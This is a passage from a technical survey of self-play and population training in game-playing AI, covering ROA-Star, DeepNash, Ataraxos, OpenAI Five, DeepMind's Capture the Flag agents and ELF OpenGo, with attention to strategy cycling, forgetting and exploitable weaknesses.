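In 2023, Huang, Wu and colleagues, another Tencent team, tested their changes against a copy of AlphaStar's league with the same computing power. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, they trained the copy for ten days on Protoss against Protoss, and its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent.

Weaker exploiters were probably a sign of stronger main agents in the original AlphaStar league, but not in the copy. When Huang and colleagues played the copy's main agent against every agent from both leagues, it won 70.2% of its games on average but only 1% against its hardest opponent. The agent still had a serious weakness that the exploiters in its own league had failed to expose.

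The new system, ROA-Star, assigns most exploiters a human strategy to follow. At 30% of restarts, an exploiter starts from the current main agent and practises a strategy that already works well for that agent. At 50%, it starts from the imitation network and practises a strategy that the main agent carries out badly. At the other 20%, it has no assigned strategy, as in AlphaStar. ROA-Star's agents also learn to predict what the opponent is hiding and earn a reward for scouting that improves the prediction.

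| After ten days | AlphaStar copy | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent's average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Main agent's lowest win rate | 1% | 44% |
| League's score against the other league, using best mixtures | 22% | 78% |

Huang and colleagues also tested the two changes separately for five days. Their chart of the main agents' lowest win rates appears to show 6% for the copy, 21% with the new exploiters, 19% with opponent prediction and 50% with both. Prediction and scouting raised the win rate from 22% to 52% against an opponent that specialised in Stalkers, and by 6 to 10 percentage points against three other specialists. Scouting may reduce the incentive to cycle, because a player who can see what the opponent is building doesn't have to guess which counter to prepare.

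These results measure robustness rather than cycling. The lowest win rate covers agents from other training runs, so it doesn't show whether an agent had forgotten how to beat its own predecessors.

Huang and colleagues also point out that AlphaStar's published replays include easy wins by Grandmaster-level players using the cannon rush, a strategy that the January 2019 league had stopped using. They attribute these losses to poor scouting. The losses show that at least one AlphaStar agent couldn't reliably stop the rush, but they don't show whether it had forgotten the defence or never learned it.

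ROA-Star was also tested in repeated play, which AlphaStar's evaluation lacked. Three professionals each played it 20 times and could study the replays between games. ROA-Star's win rate fell as they learned more about it, but it finished 12–8, 10–10 and 10–10 against them.

### DeepNash: self-play with a moving reference

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights, so good players must bluff and vary their play.

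*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepNash, a DeepMind system that learns Stratego without a league. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes DeepNash as a neural-network version of an earlier method, regularised Nash dynamics.

The method starts with a reference policy, which can be a copy of the current one, and charges each player for moving away from it. If player $i$ chooses action $a_i$ and the opponent $j$ chooses $a_j$, player $i$'s reward becomes

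$$r_i' = r_i - \eta\ln\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\rho_i(a_i)} + \eta\ln\frac{\pi_j(a_j)}{\rho_j(a_j)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the game's own reward, $\pi$ is a player's current policy, $\rho$ is the reference and $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty. A player loses reward for choosing an action more often than the reference does and gains reward for choosing it less often. The opponent's reward changes by the opposite amount, so the altered game is still zero-sum. Self-play continues until the policies settle. They then become the new reference, and the process repeats.

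Matching pennies shows why this works. Two players, Even and Odd, each choose heads or tails. Even wins 1 if the choices match, and Odd wins 1 if they differ. The only safe strategy for either player is to choose heads half the time.

Suppose Even starts by playing heads 80% of the time and Odd 50%. Odd learns to favour tails, so Even moves towards tails too, and Odd then switches to heads. With ordinary rewards and very small updates, the percentages of heads for Even and Odd go from (80, 50) to (50, 20), (20, 50), (50, 80) and back to (80, 50). The players repeat this loop forever without getting closer to the 50/50 mix.

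The penalty acts as friction. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that Even and Odd choose heads, with log-odds $u=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $v=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. In the altered game, learning follows

$$\frac{du}{dt}=2(2q-1)-\eta(u-u_\rho),\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=-2(2p-1)-\eta(v-v_\rho)$$

where $u_\rho$ and $v_\rho$ are the reference's log-odds. The first term in each equation drives the players around the loop. The second pulls them towards the reference, and the pull gets stronger as they move away, so they spiral into a single resting point.

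That point isn't the solution yet, because the penalty still pulls the players toward the old reference. With $\eta=1$, Even first settles at 67% heads and Odd at 33% heads. Tails is then worth 0.67 more to Even than heads, but the penalty on tails is also 0.67 larger, so the two cancel and Even stops changing its strategy. Moving the reference to this point removes the penalty there, and learning can continue.

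| Round | Even plays heads | Odd plays heads | Best counter's win rate against the more predictable player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 51% | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 41% | 41% | 59% |
| 4 | 41% | 50% | 59% |
| 5 | 45% | 54% | 55% |
| 6 | 50% | 55% | 55% |

The reference still circles the even mix, but it gets closer each round. Near the even mix, each round multiplies the distance in log-odds by about $1/\sqrt{1+1/\eta^2}$, or 0.71 when $\eta=1$. A smaller penalty allows more progress per round, but its damping is weaker, so each round takes longer to settle. When the reference stops moving, the players' policies match it and the penalty has no effect, so the solution to the altered game also solves the original.

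Unlike in fictitious self-play, the newest policy itself converges, so training doesn't need a pool of old opponents. In Stratego, however, a neural network can only approximate each solution, so the exact result for matching pennies doesn't guarantee convergence there.

The loop in matching pennies is a mathematical fact about a small game, and this method was used in Stratego as a precaution based on that fact. DeepNash's published results against people don't test for cycles either. It won 42 of 50 games on the Gravon website in April 2022 and ranked third there. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, expected it to do very well at the World Championship. In a demonstration at the 2023 event, it won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players it met beat it.

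### Ataraxos and newer self-play systems

The 2023 result comes from *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), by Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, who built a rival Stratego system called Ataraxos. They wanted to test it against DeepNash, but DeepMind told them that DeepNash's code no longer works.

Ataraxos also uses a penalty instead of a league, but the reference policy for its moves stays fixed. This policy picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it. The penalty starts strong to keep the trained policy varied, then gradually weakens so that the policy can approach good play in the real game. The updates also shrink, because large updates under a weak penalty could restart the cycling. Sokota and colleagues say this damps learning that would otherwise be "cyclical, divergent, or chaotic".

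They report a different failure from tuning the penalty. When they weakened it too quickly, the agent improved fast at first, but its play lost variety. It then had little capacity to learn and was often easy to exploit. Weakening the penalty too slowly left the agent underdeveloped.

In tests with three random seeds, skipping the scheduled decrease in either the penalty or the learning rate clearly affected playing strength. The team measured strength against one fixed opponent, so the results would not show a cycle among checkpoints.

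Ataraxos uses a similar penalty when it looks ahead during a game, to discourage the search from moving away from the network's policy. The network alone rated 2,095 Elo. Adding search raised this to 2,218 with the penalty but lowered it to 1,733 without it, because the search exploited quirks of its own network that other opponents didn't share.

Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. He knew it wouldn't adapt to him, and the games took place over three weeks, so he had time to look for a repeatable weakness. The result is strong evidence that Ataraxos had no easily found weakness, but it is weak evidence of how its play changed during training.

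The same is true of a more recent system for Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used plain self-play with rewards only for wins and losses. After seven days of training on four GPUs, their agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

Straka and colleagues found that a running average of the network's weights consistently played better than the latest weights. Sokota and colleagues found that averaging gave similar or better results and less variation between training runs. If a network were circling around a good strategy, averaging its weights might bring it closer to that strategy. But averaging also smooths out ordinary noise in the updates, so the improvement isn't evidence of a cycle.

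## OpenAI Five: playing past versions to prevent strategy collapse

OpenAI trained its Dota 2 systems with a simpler precaution than a league. It used a single agent, which played mostly against its own latest version and partly against saved past versions.

Dota 2 is a computer game in which two teams of five each try to destroy a building in the other's base. Each player controls a hero, a character with special abilities who gets stronger by collecting gold and buying items. Computer-controlled fighters called creeps march towards each base in waves, and towers guard the way. As in StarCraft, each team sees only what is near its own units and buildings. OpenAI built a bot for one-against-one games in 2017, followed in 2018 by OpenAI Five, which played a restricted version of the team game.

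### A bait and its counter

In August 2017, the one-against-one bot played professionals at The International, the game's annual championship. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the team tested a new version about three hours before a match. The bot lost a lot of health during the first wave of creeps, and the team considered going back to an earlier version. But the bot then played superbly. The team concluded that the bot, which had trained against copies of itself, was baiting its opponents into attacking too aggressively.

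With more self-play, the bot learned to counter the bait. In the meantime, OpenAI used an older version for the first wave and the new one for the rest of the game. The combined bot won its next match 10–0.

This is the closest thing to a strategy cycle in OpenAI's accounts, but it has only two steps, a bait and a counter. To complete a cycle, the old way of playing the first wave would have to beat the counter, or the bait would have to start working again, and OpenAI reports neither. The team also nearly discarded a better version because its new strategy looked like a fault in the first minutes of play.

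### What OpenAI meant by strategy collapse

To avoid "strategy collapse", OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against itself and 20% against its past selves (OpenAI, 2018). OpenAI used the term without defining it in its June 2018 announcement of the system. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) defines it as an agent forgetting how to play against a wide variety of opponents because it needs only a few strategies to beat its immediate predecessor.

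Neither account reports a strategy collapse. OpenAI also doesn't report a run without past opponents, so it is unknown whether their absence would have caused one. The original OpenAI Five run, the later run from scratch, and the baseline for the paper's small experiments all played 20% of games against past versions. *AI in Human-computer Gaming (2021)*, a survey, nevertheless states as fact that this mix avoids strategy collapse.

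OpenAI did test another of its precautions. At one stage, the agents tended to move as a group of five along a single lane, one of the three paths between the bases, and gave up the resources in the other two. OpenAI responded by assigning heroes to lanes at random in training and penalising them for leaving. Berner and colleagues later compared short training runs with and without these assignments and found little benefit, which shows why a test of the 20% share would have mattered. That share might have helped more than the lane assignments, since past opponents greatly reduced forgetting in AlphaStar's small-scale tests, but those tests used a larger share of past opponents.

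Sahni (2018) argued in a commentary that playing past versions stabilises training but isn't a complete solution. Past versions can only help an agent remember strategies that have already appeared in its own games.

### How OpenAI Five chose past opponents

OpenAI added the current agent to the pool of past opponents every ten iterations, where an iteration is a block of 32 updates to the network. Each past version $i$ had a quality score $q_i$, and a new entry started with the highest score in the pool. The chance of choosing version $i$ from a pool of $N$ was

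$$p_i=\frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{q_j}}$$

If the past version won, its score stayed the same. If the current agent won, the score fell:

$$q_i\leftarrow q_i-\frac{\eta}{Np_i},\qquad \eta=0.01$$

For example, suppose the pool holds three versions, A, B and C, with scores of 0, 0 and −1. The agent plays A and wins. A had a 42.2% chance of being selected, so its score falls by $0.01/(3\times0.422)=0.0079$.

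| Past version | Score before | Chance before | Score after | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 42.2% | −0.0079 | 42.0% |
| B | 0 | 42.2% | 0 | 42.4% |
| C | −1 | 15.5% | −1 | 15.6% |

A win against C would have lowered C's score by 0.021, almost three times as much. Dividing by $p_i$ compensates for the agent playing C less often. On average, each version's score therefore falls at a rate that depends on the agent's win rate against it, not on how often they meet.

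The scores never rise. If the agent forgets how to beat an old version, that version's score stops falling, but the version is selected more often only as the other scores drop. AlphaStar's prioritised selection could respond more directly because it used current estimates of win rates.

A rough calculation suggests that this recovery could be slow. OpenAI Five ran for about 220,000 iterations, so the pool would have held about 22,000 versions by the end. At OpenAI's average of 250 years of play a day and 45 minutes a game, the agent played about 580,000 games a day against past versions. Suppose one old version's score is 3 points below the top, which makes it 5% as likely to be chosen as the top versions. The agent suddenly starts losing every game against it but still wins 60% against the top versions. The old version would take about 19 days to become as likely an opponent as the top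 versions. Early in training, with a pool of 1,000 versions, it would take about a day.

The scores could also have shown when the agent forgot how to beat an old version, because that version's score would rise above those of neighbouring versions. Berner and colleagues published a chart of the selection chances at several points in early training, but they discuss only how steeply the chances fall for older versions. A steep fall means that the agent is quickly surpassing its past versions. Later in the chart, the chances are spread over many more past versions, which they take as a sign of slower progress.

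### Surgery: changing the network without starting again

OpenAI Five's main run lasted from June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019. During the run, Valve, the game's publisher, released new versions with different items, abilities and maps, and OpenAI gave the agent more information and more actions to choose from. Developers usually retrain from scratch after such changes, but a run took months and OpenAI made a major change about every two weeks. It therefore altered the trained network to fit each change and continued training, a process it called surgery. More than twenty surgeries succeeded, and many other attempts failed.

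The aim was for the altered network to play exactly as before. Suppose that one layer of the network computes $y=Wx$ from its inputs $x$, and OpenAI wants to add new inputs $x'$, such as the time until certain creeps appear. It gives the new inputs a weight of zero:

$$\hat{y}=\begin{bmatrix}W&0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}x\\x'\end{bmatrix}=Wx=y$$

The output is unchanged, so the agent loses no skill. If the new information is useful, training moves the weights away from zero.

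OpenAI could do this only approximately when it doubled the network's memory layer from 2,048 to 4,096 units in August 2018, which increased the number of weights from about 44 million to 157 million. With weights of zero, all the new memory units would have behaved identically, and training could never have given them different roles. OpenAI instead used small random weights, choosing the largest scale that didn't noticeably lower the agent's rating.

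When Valve released a new version of the game, OpenAI usually just switched the training games to it, because the old policy played well enough to adapt. It preferred to introduce new features gradually, raising their share of training games from 0% to 100%. After each surgery, it set the learning rate to zero for several hours so that games from the new set-up could replace the old ones before learning resumed.

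OpenAI had to perform the same surgery on every past opponent. If a conversion was inexact, the frozen versions would permanently play worse, weakening the pool meant to prevent strategy collapse. *Neural Network Surgery with Sets* (Raiman, Zhang and Dennison, 2019) later proposed a way to automatically determine which weights a change affects.

### Drops in strength during the main run

OpenAI measured progress with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. Each version it tested played 750 games against reference agents with fixed ratings, most of them saved from OpenAI Five's training. An agent rated about 8.3 points above its opponent was expected to win 80% of the time.

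To get more information from each rating game, OpenAI tried to use only reference agents rated within 10 points of the version being tested. This would make a strategy cycle hard to detect. If a new version lost to a much older one, its rating would hardly reflect the weakness, because the two would rarely meet in a rating game. They could still meet in the 20% of training games played against past versions.

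One clear drop in skill came from buyback, which lets a player pay to revive a dead hero immediately. A script had controlled buyback, and when OpenAI gave the network full control of it all at once, the network used it badly. Both sides in self-play then adapted their whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback, and the agent's overall skill fell significantly. Berner and colleagues thought the agent would probably have recovered, but only after repeating a lot of training. OpenAI instead introduced the action gradually. If the agent's rating fell while a feature was being introduced, OpenAI went back and tried again more slowly.

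With other new actions, an agent could quickly learn never to use the action, and then fail to learn, or even unlearn, the skills that depended on it. This forgetting came from a change in the available actions rather than from a narrow range of opponents.

Because OpenAI reversed failures, the final history contains fewer drops in performance than the team saw. The run included only 180 days of training over ten calendar months, partly because of restarts and reversals, and the published list of surgeries omits those that OpenAI reversed after training failures.

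The rating curve also makes early agents look weaker than they were, because OpenAI rated every agent on the final version of the game, which the early ones had never trained on. The same bias affects one of the few published comparisons between distant versions, OpenAI's (2019) report that the April 2019 agent won 99.9% of its games against the August 2018 agent. Even allowing for the bias, that result is good evidence that the later agent hadn't forgotten how to beat that particular predecessor.

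### Rerun: the same game from scratch

After retiring OpenAI Five, OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch. It used the final version of the game, the final network design and a simpler schedule of training settings. After two months and about 20% of the original run's computing power, Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it.

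Berner and colleagues concluded that the agent that had undergone surgery levelled off at a lower strength than an agent trained from scratch could reach. They still considered surgery worthwhile, because the final design came from lessons learned during the long run. Training from scratch for two months after each of the twenty surgeries would have taken 40 months instead of ten, although they acknowledged that OpenAI would probably have made fewer changes in that case.

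Rerun doesn't seem to have won with a trick that worked only against OpenAI Five, because it trained only against itself and its past versions. It had also reached a rating of 258 after 42 days, above the 254 of the version that beat the world champions. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of surgery, because Rerun also had better training settings and the full set of observations from the start, and OpenAI trained only one agent with surgery and one without.

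One small result suggests that leftovers from old designs affected play. Surgery couldn't easily remove inputs, so the network kept 128 learned numbers from an abandoned experiment. While investigating a failed surgery, a team member set them to zero, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original. OpenAI couldn't explain why zero was special, but suspected that training hadn't found the improvement because it barely changed the agent's training reward, which also counted things like gold and kills.

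Rerun also produced a regression that OpenAI hadn't seen in the main run. It involved the Divine Rapier, an item that drops when its owner dies and that an enemy can then pick up. As the agents started to use it, their reward and their rating against the reference agents fell. OpenAI repeated the experiment with the item banned, and the rating continued to rise.

OpenAI suspected that the order of training caused the regression. A setting called team spirit controls how much the five heroes share their rewards. At 0, each hero receives only its own reward, and at 1 they all receive the team's average. The original run added the Rapier after team spirit had reached 1. In Rerun, the item was available from the start, when team spirit was 0.3. Losing a valuable item to the enemy may have made rewards vary so much that the network couldn't learn to predict them. The repeat run shows that the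 Rapier triggered the regression, but it doesn't test this explanation. To test it, OpenAI would have had to keep the item and raise team spirit first.

### How people beat the 2017 bot

Human players found weaknesses that training against past versions probably wouldn't have fixed. In one of the 2017 games, the professional player Pajkatt bought a magic wand unusually early, lured the bot into a fight and used the wand to heal himself. The bot was normally good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played against an early wand. OpenAI added his choice of items to those used in training.

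OpenAI then invited players at The International to beat the bot by any means possible. In over 1,000 games, they found three methods:

- They lured newly arrived creeps into chasing them around the map, until dozens were following and the bot's tower eventually fell.
- They bought two items that made them much faster than the bot, which gave them an early kill and a head start towards the second kill they needed.
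- They hit the bot with three to five quick attacks at the very start of the game, which took a lot of skill.

OpenAI wrote that it could fix these weaknesses the same way as Pajkatt's, but it doesn't report doing so. It moved on to the five-player game, where it expected the agent would need to handle strange situations it had never seen.

OpenAI had more success randomising properties such as health, speed and starting level in training games, so that the agent saw a wider range of situations. When one test player kept beating the 2017 bot, OpenAI increased the randomisation and the player began to lose. OpenAI Five used the same randomisation from the start.

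### How people beat OpenAI Five

In August 2018, OpenAI Five beat a team of strong players twice but lost the third game after the audience deliberately gave it a bad set of heroes. OpenAI (2018) reported that the system's own estimate of its chance of winning that game was 2.9%. A few days later, OpenAI Five lost two of three private games against Team Secret, a professional team.

OpenAI Five then lost both of its games at The International. Only six days before the second loss, OpenAI had started training it under a new rule that gave each team one courier, a unit that delivers items and that opponents can kill, instead of one invulnerable courier per hero. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says the developers had expected a temporary drop in performance, but it doesn't attribute the losses to the change. It calls for more training, bug fixes and less reliance on scripts. The developers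 had also repeatedly changed the learning rate by hand in the last few days before the event, hoping for a sudden improvement. Berner and colleagues later described this as a poor way to choose settings, though they don't link it to a fall in rating.

The paper lists 12 major matches against professional teams from October 2018 onwards, and OpenAI Five won all of them, including two games against the world champions, OG, in April 2019. OpenAI credited the improvement since The International to eight times as much training.

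From April 18 to 21, 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five to find out whether people could reliably beat it. The agent won 7,215 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. In 3,140 of its wins, the human team had abandoned the game. Without those games, the win rate would still be 99.0%.

GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that one team won ten games, three teams won three in a row and four won two in a row. These streaks are consistent with Player.One's count of 22 winning teams, but not with the 29 in OpenAI's paper. If 29 teams shared the 42 victories and one team won ten, at most four others could have won more than once, but the reported streaks require seven. On either count, most of the winning teams won only once.

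The important exception is the team that won ten games, all in a row according to Player.One. Even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten straight only about once in 1,000 attempts, so this team had almost certainly found an approach that worked repeatedly. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OpenAI had switched off learning during the event, so teams could repeat a successful approach without the agent adapting to it.

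Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that players had worked together to catalogue OpenAI Five's weaknesses but hadn't found an easy exploit of the kind that defeats scripted bots. OpenAI had already announced that it was retiring the agent from competition, and shut it down on April 22. OpenAI's paper doesn't describe how the winning teams played or report testing Rerun against their methods.

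## Capture the Flag agents: behaviours that appeared and faded

In 2018, DeepMind trained thirty agents at the same time to play Capture the Flag. They played with and against each other's current versions, never against frozen opponents or their own past versions. Midway through training, the agents often followed a teammate around the map, but by the end they had mostly stopped. DeepMind thinks they had found a better way to cooperate, which is plausible, but the published measurements don't rule out other explanations.

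Capture the Flag is a mode of the first-person shooter Quake III Arena. Each team has a base with a flag. To score, a player takes the opponents' flag, carries it home and touches their own flag, which must be in its place. Players can tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to their base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. A team that only attacks may be unable to score because the other side has taken its flag.

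The fullest account is a 2018 preprint with a long supplement, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues). *Science* published a revised version in 2019 as *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*.

### How the population trained

Each agent had its own neural network, saw only a low-resolution picture of the game and couldn't communicate with its teammate outside the game. Each agent played about 450,000 games, which would take over four years in real time. The agents trained in either newly generated indoor mazes or a set of about 1,000 outdoor landscapes.

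For each two-against-two game, the system picked one agent at random and then three others, favouring agents of similar strength. The weight of each candidate was

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{(x-0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{6}$$

where $x$ is the first agent's predicted chance of beating the candidate. An equally strong agent has a weight of 1. An agent that the first should beat 67% of the time has a weight of 0.61, and the weight falls to 0.14 at 83% and 0.03 at 95%. The system then divided the four agents into teams at random, so an agent had to cope with unfamiliar teammates as well as unfamiliar opponents.

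The predictions came from Elo ratings, not from past results between the two agents. If one agent had found a trick that beat an equally rated agent nine times out of ten, they would meet no more often than before. AlphaStar's league later used measured win rates, which would have revealed such a lopsided matchup.

While the agents learned, population-based training compared pairs of them at intervals. If one agent was clearly weaker, it received a copy of the stronger agent's network, training settings and rewards. Jaderberg and colleagues describe the threshold as a win probability of "less than 70%", which, taken literally, would include evenly matched agents. They presumably mean that the stronger agent needed an expected win rate of at least 70%. Because a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings, two copies of one agent have a 70% chance of beating two copies of another when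 the agents' ratings differ by about 74 points.

After an agent copied another, each inherited setting or reward had a 5% chance of going up or down by 20%. One setting, which controlled how often part of the network updated, was instead redrawn at random. The agent then trained for at least 1,000 games before it could change this way again.

The final result of a game gave agents too little information to learn from, and an agent trained by plain self-play with only that reward learned nothing. The population's agents instead learned from 13 kinds of event. Eight earned a reward, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or seeing a teammate score, and five brought a penalty, such as an opponent scoring. Each agent began with rewards and penalties of equal size. Mutation and copying then changed these sizes, keeping those of highly rated agents. None of the 13 events involved staying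 near a teammate or standing in a particular place, so agents could learn such habits only through their consequences.

### How DeepMind identified the behaviours

To identify the agents' behaviours, Jaderberg and colleagues cut recorded games into two-second clips. They described each moment of a clip with 56 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent was in its own base, could see its teammate or had lost its flag to an opponent. A neural network compressed each clip into 128 numbers, and a statistical method sorted the clips into 32 clusters of similar play. They could then interpret clusters as behaviours, such as defending the home base, and count how often each occurred at different stages of training.

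With this method, the researchers did not have to decide in advance which behaviours to look for, but they did choose the number of clusters, 32, and a different number might have split or merged some behaviours. A cluster also describes where players are and what they see, but not why they are there, so an agent that happens to take the same route as its teammate could look as if it were following.

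For each agent they analysed, the researchers recorded 1,000 games in which two copies of it played two copies of Bot 3, the middle of five levels of scripted opponent. Because the opponent was the same at every stage of training, any decline in following came from changes in the agent. But an agent might have followed its teammate more or less often against the other agents it was training with, and those games would show whether following had stopped working.

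### Camping, following and defending

Jaderberg and colleagues chart three of the 32 behaviours over the 450,000 games. They describe the curves in the text without giving percentages.

| Behaviour | Possible use | Course over training |
|---|---|---|
| Camping in the opponents' base | Taking the flag as soon as it reappears | Discovered early |
| Following a teammate | Escorting a teammate who has the flag | Very common midway, then mostly disappeared |
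| Defending the home base | Stopping the opponents from taking the flag | Became common again towards the end |

Home defence is the only behaviour here that became less common and then recovered. Jaderberg and colleagues link the recovery to a change in the agent's rewards. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the opponents score both doubled. The larger penalty gave the agent more reason to stay at home. The recovery would count as a strategy cycle only if older agents also started to beat newer ones, and nothing in the paper suggests that they did.

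The agents kept getting stronger while these changes took place. According to the rating chart in DeepMind's post *Capture the Flag* (2019), they overtook average human players after about 100,000 games and strong ones after about 180,000, and they finished with an Elo rating of nearly 1,600. Their overall mix of behaviours was closest to that of human players after 200,000 games, when they were slightly better than strong humans, and it became less human-like as they improved further.

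### Why teammate-following may have faded

In the 2019 post, Jaderberg and colleagues write that agents followed teammates less as they learned "to cooperate in a more complementary manner". Two players who travel together can protect a flag carrier, but they leave their own base empty. If they split up, one can attack while the other defends. The return of home defence late in training and the rising rating both fit this explanation.

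A separate test shows that the final agents worked well together. DeepMind removed the opponents and counted how many flags two copies of an agent could capture in a game. The final agents averaged 37, compared with 14 for the scripted bots and 23 for agents with a simpler memory design. Agents trained specifically for this task captured 44. But the test compares different kinds of agent at the end of training, and the explanation is about a change during training. Comparing agents from the middle and the end of the same run would have been more useful.

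Opponents may instead have learned to counter an agent following its teammate, for example by raiding the empty base whenever both players left it. Following would then have become less useful even if the agents had found no better strategy in general, and it might have worked again once opponents stopped raiding, which would be the beginning of a strategy cycle. DeepMind could have tested for this by playing agents from the middle of training against later agents and checking whether the later ones won by more than their ratings predicted. The paper doesn't report such games, or how often teams won when one player followed the other.

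A third possibility is that following teammates disappeared by drift, without having become a worse way to play. Population-based training makes this easier than ordinary self-play. Suppose an agent that rarely follows its teammate happens to have a better learning rate. It becomes stronger, and its network replaces those of weaker agents, including some that often follow. Following becomes rarer across the population even though it wasn't why those agents lost.

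The rewards could have drifted in the same way. If copying happened as often as the rules allowed, each reward would have mutated about 22 times over 450,000 games. With increases and decreases equally likely, each would have had about a one-in-seven chance of at least doubling by mutation alone. That would be about two of the 13 rewards, and the published chart includes only three of the 13. Copying was probably less frequent, which would make chance a weaker explanation. Still, the growth in the penalty for letting opponents score doesn't prove that it helped agents win.

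The published evidence counts against one form of drift, in which the agents forgot how to follow teammates. After about 45,000 games, the agent's network contained information about whether its teammate had the flag. By about 200,000 games, a single neuron responded only to that situation, and the trained agent had such neurons too. It could therefore still recognise when following a teammate would be useful. The paper also illustrates teammate-following with a moment from one of the trained agent's games, so the behaviour hadn't vanished completely.

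The evidence doesn't show which of the other explanations is correct, and more than one may be. Agents could have stopped following teammates because opponents punished it, then found a better way to cooperate. Repeating the run would help identify drift, because a habit lost by chance should survive in some runs. Thirty agents in one population don't count as 30 separate runs, because they keep copying each other.

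### No reported defeats by earlier agents

Neither the preprint nor the post shows a later agent losing to an earlier one. The ratings are also better evidence of progress than a chain of matches between neighbouring versions. Jaderberg and colleagues rated saved copies of the agent from different stages of training in tournaments that also included other types of agent, scripted bots and people. They fixed the rating of one bot, Bot 4, at 1,000. A population that was only cycling through the same strategies would have been unlikely to keep rising on that scale.

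As with OpenAI Five, the ratings could still hide losses to particular opponents. The tournaments drew all four players at random, so two copies of an early agent would seldom have faced two copies of a late one. The researchers had games between agents from different stages but published ratings and average win rates instead of results for each pair of stages.

We also can't tell whether the population prevented cycling that self-play would have caused. Jaderberg and colleagues say that self-play can be unstable and that a varied population makes training more stable. In their comparison, an agent trained by self-play with the game's standard points as rewards levelled off below the strong human players, which isn't the same as cycling. That run also lacked population-based training to tune its settings, so its lower rating could have come from poor settings, a lack of varied opponents,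 or both.

### What a population does and doesn't guarantee

In a population, each agent plays with and against a range of others, and one agent's bad update affects only some of the games. But nothing forces the agents to stay different, and copying the stronger ones makes them more alike. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of maintaining diversity among their method's limitations. They also call the copying process greedy, meaning that it favours agents that are winning now. An agent with an unusual strategy may be overwritten before the strategy has had time to develop.

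The population had no saved opponents, so the only record of past behaviours was in the agents' own networks. Once all 30 agents had stopped using a behaviour, none of them would practise against it. The same could have happened with AlphaStar's discarded rushes, but its league kept frozen copies of the agents that had used them.

Two professional games testers exposed weaknesses in the trained agents that population training hadn't removed. They played as a team against two agents on one complex map that the agents hadn't trained on. After six hours of practice, the testers could win consistently. They had studied and mapped the agents' favourite routes, and they talked to each other throughout the game to avoid those routes while carrying the flag.

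DeepMind then switched to a new map for every game, as in training. The testers could no longer find a reliable strategy, and they won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%. The main text of the preprint includes only this second result, and the successful strategy is described in the supplement. The contrast suggests that changing maps protected the agents by making their routes harder to study, although their play may have been just as predictable in other ways. In a later study with agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, the testers won 30% of their games.

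Playing opponents from outside the population tests agents better than playing more games within it. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) warns that a policy that works against a fixed set of other players may become useless when those players change. It proposes testing agents against separately trained populations that they never learn from. For the Capture the Flag agents, such a population could have included players that still followed their teammates.

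In its 2019 post, DeepMind says that AlphaStar built partly on reinforcement learning in a population of agents. It also says that it had extended the Capture the Flag methods to the full version of Quake III Arena, with professionally made maps and other game modes. Early results suggested that the agents were starting to challenge DeepMind's own researchers.

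## ELF OpenGo: fluctuating strength and the trouble with ladders

In 2018, Facebook's AI research group re-created AlphaZero for Go. It named the system ELF OpenGo and released what DeepMind had kept private, including the code and the trained network. ELF OpenGo played at a superhuman level, but its strength fluctuated throughout training. It also never fully mastered ladders, forced chases of stones across the board that human beginners learn early.

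### The training run

Tian and Zitnick (2018), in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, announced the first version, a prototype that won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. Nobody could repeat the training run because the team had changed the code partway through, so the team trained a second network from scratch. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, describe this second run and measure the new network against the prototype.

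The run followed AlphaZero's method, without AlphaGo Zero's rule that a new network had to win more than 55% of its games against the current best network to replace it. About 2,000 GPUs played the games, and eight more trained the network on batches of 2,048 positions. The learning rate was 0.01 for the first 500,000 training steps, 0.001 for the next 500,000 and 0.0001 for the last 500,000. After 16 days, the system had played about 20 million games.

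The training window held 500,000 games, as in AlphaGo Zero. At about 13 new games per step, it covered only roughly the last 38,000 steps, or about 2.5% of the run.

According to Plaat, DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero's training was smooth, with none of the oscillation or forgetting that earlier researchers had seen in self-play. But Tian and colleagues saw plenty of variation in their re-creation, ELF OpenGo.

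### Two ratings that disagree

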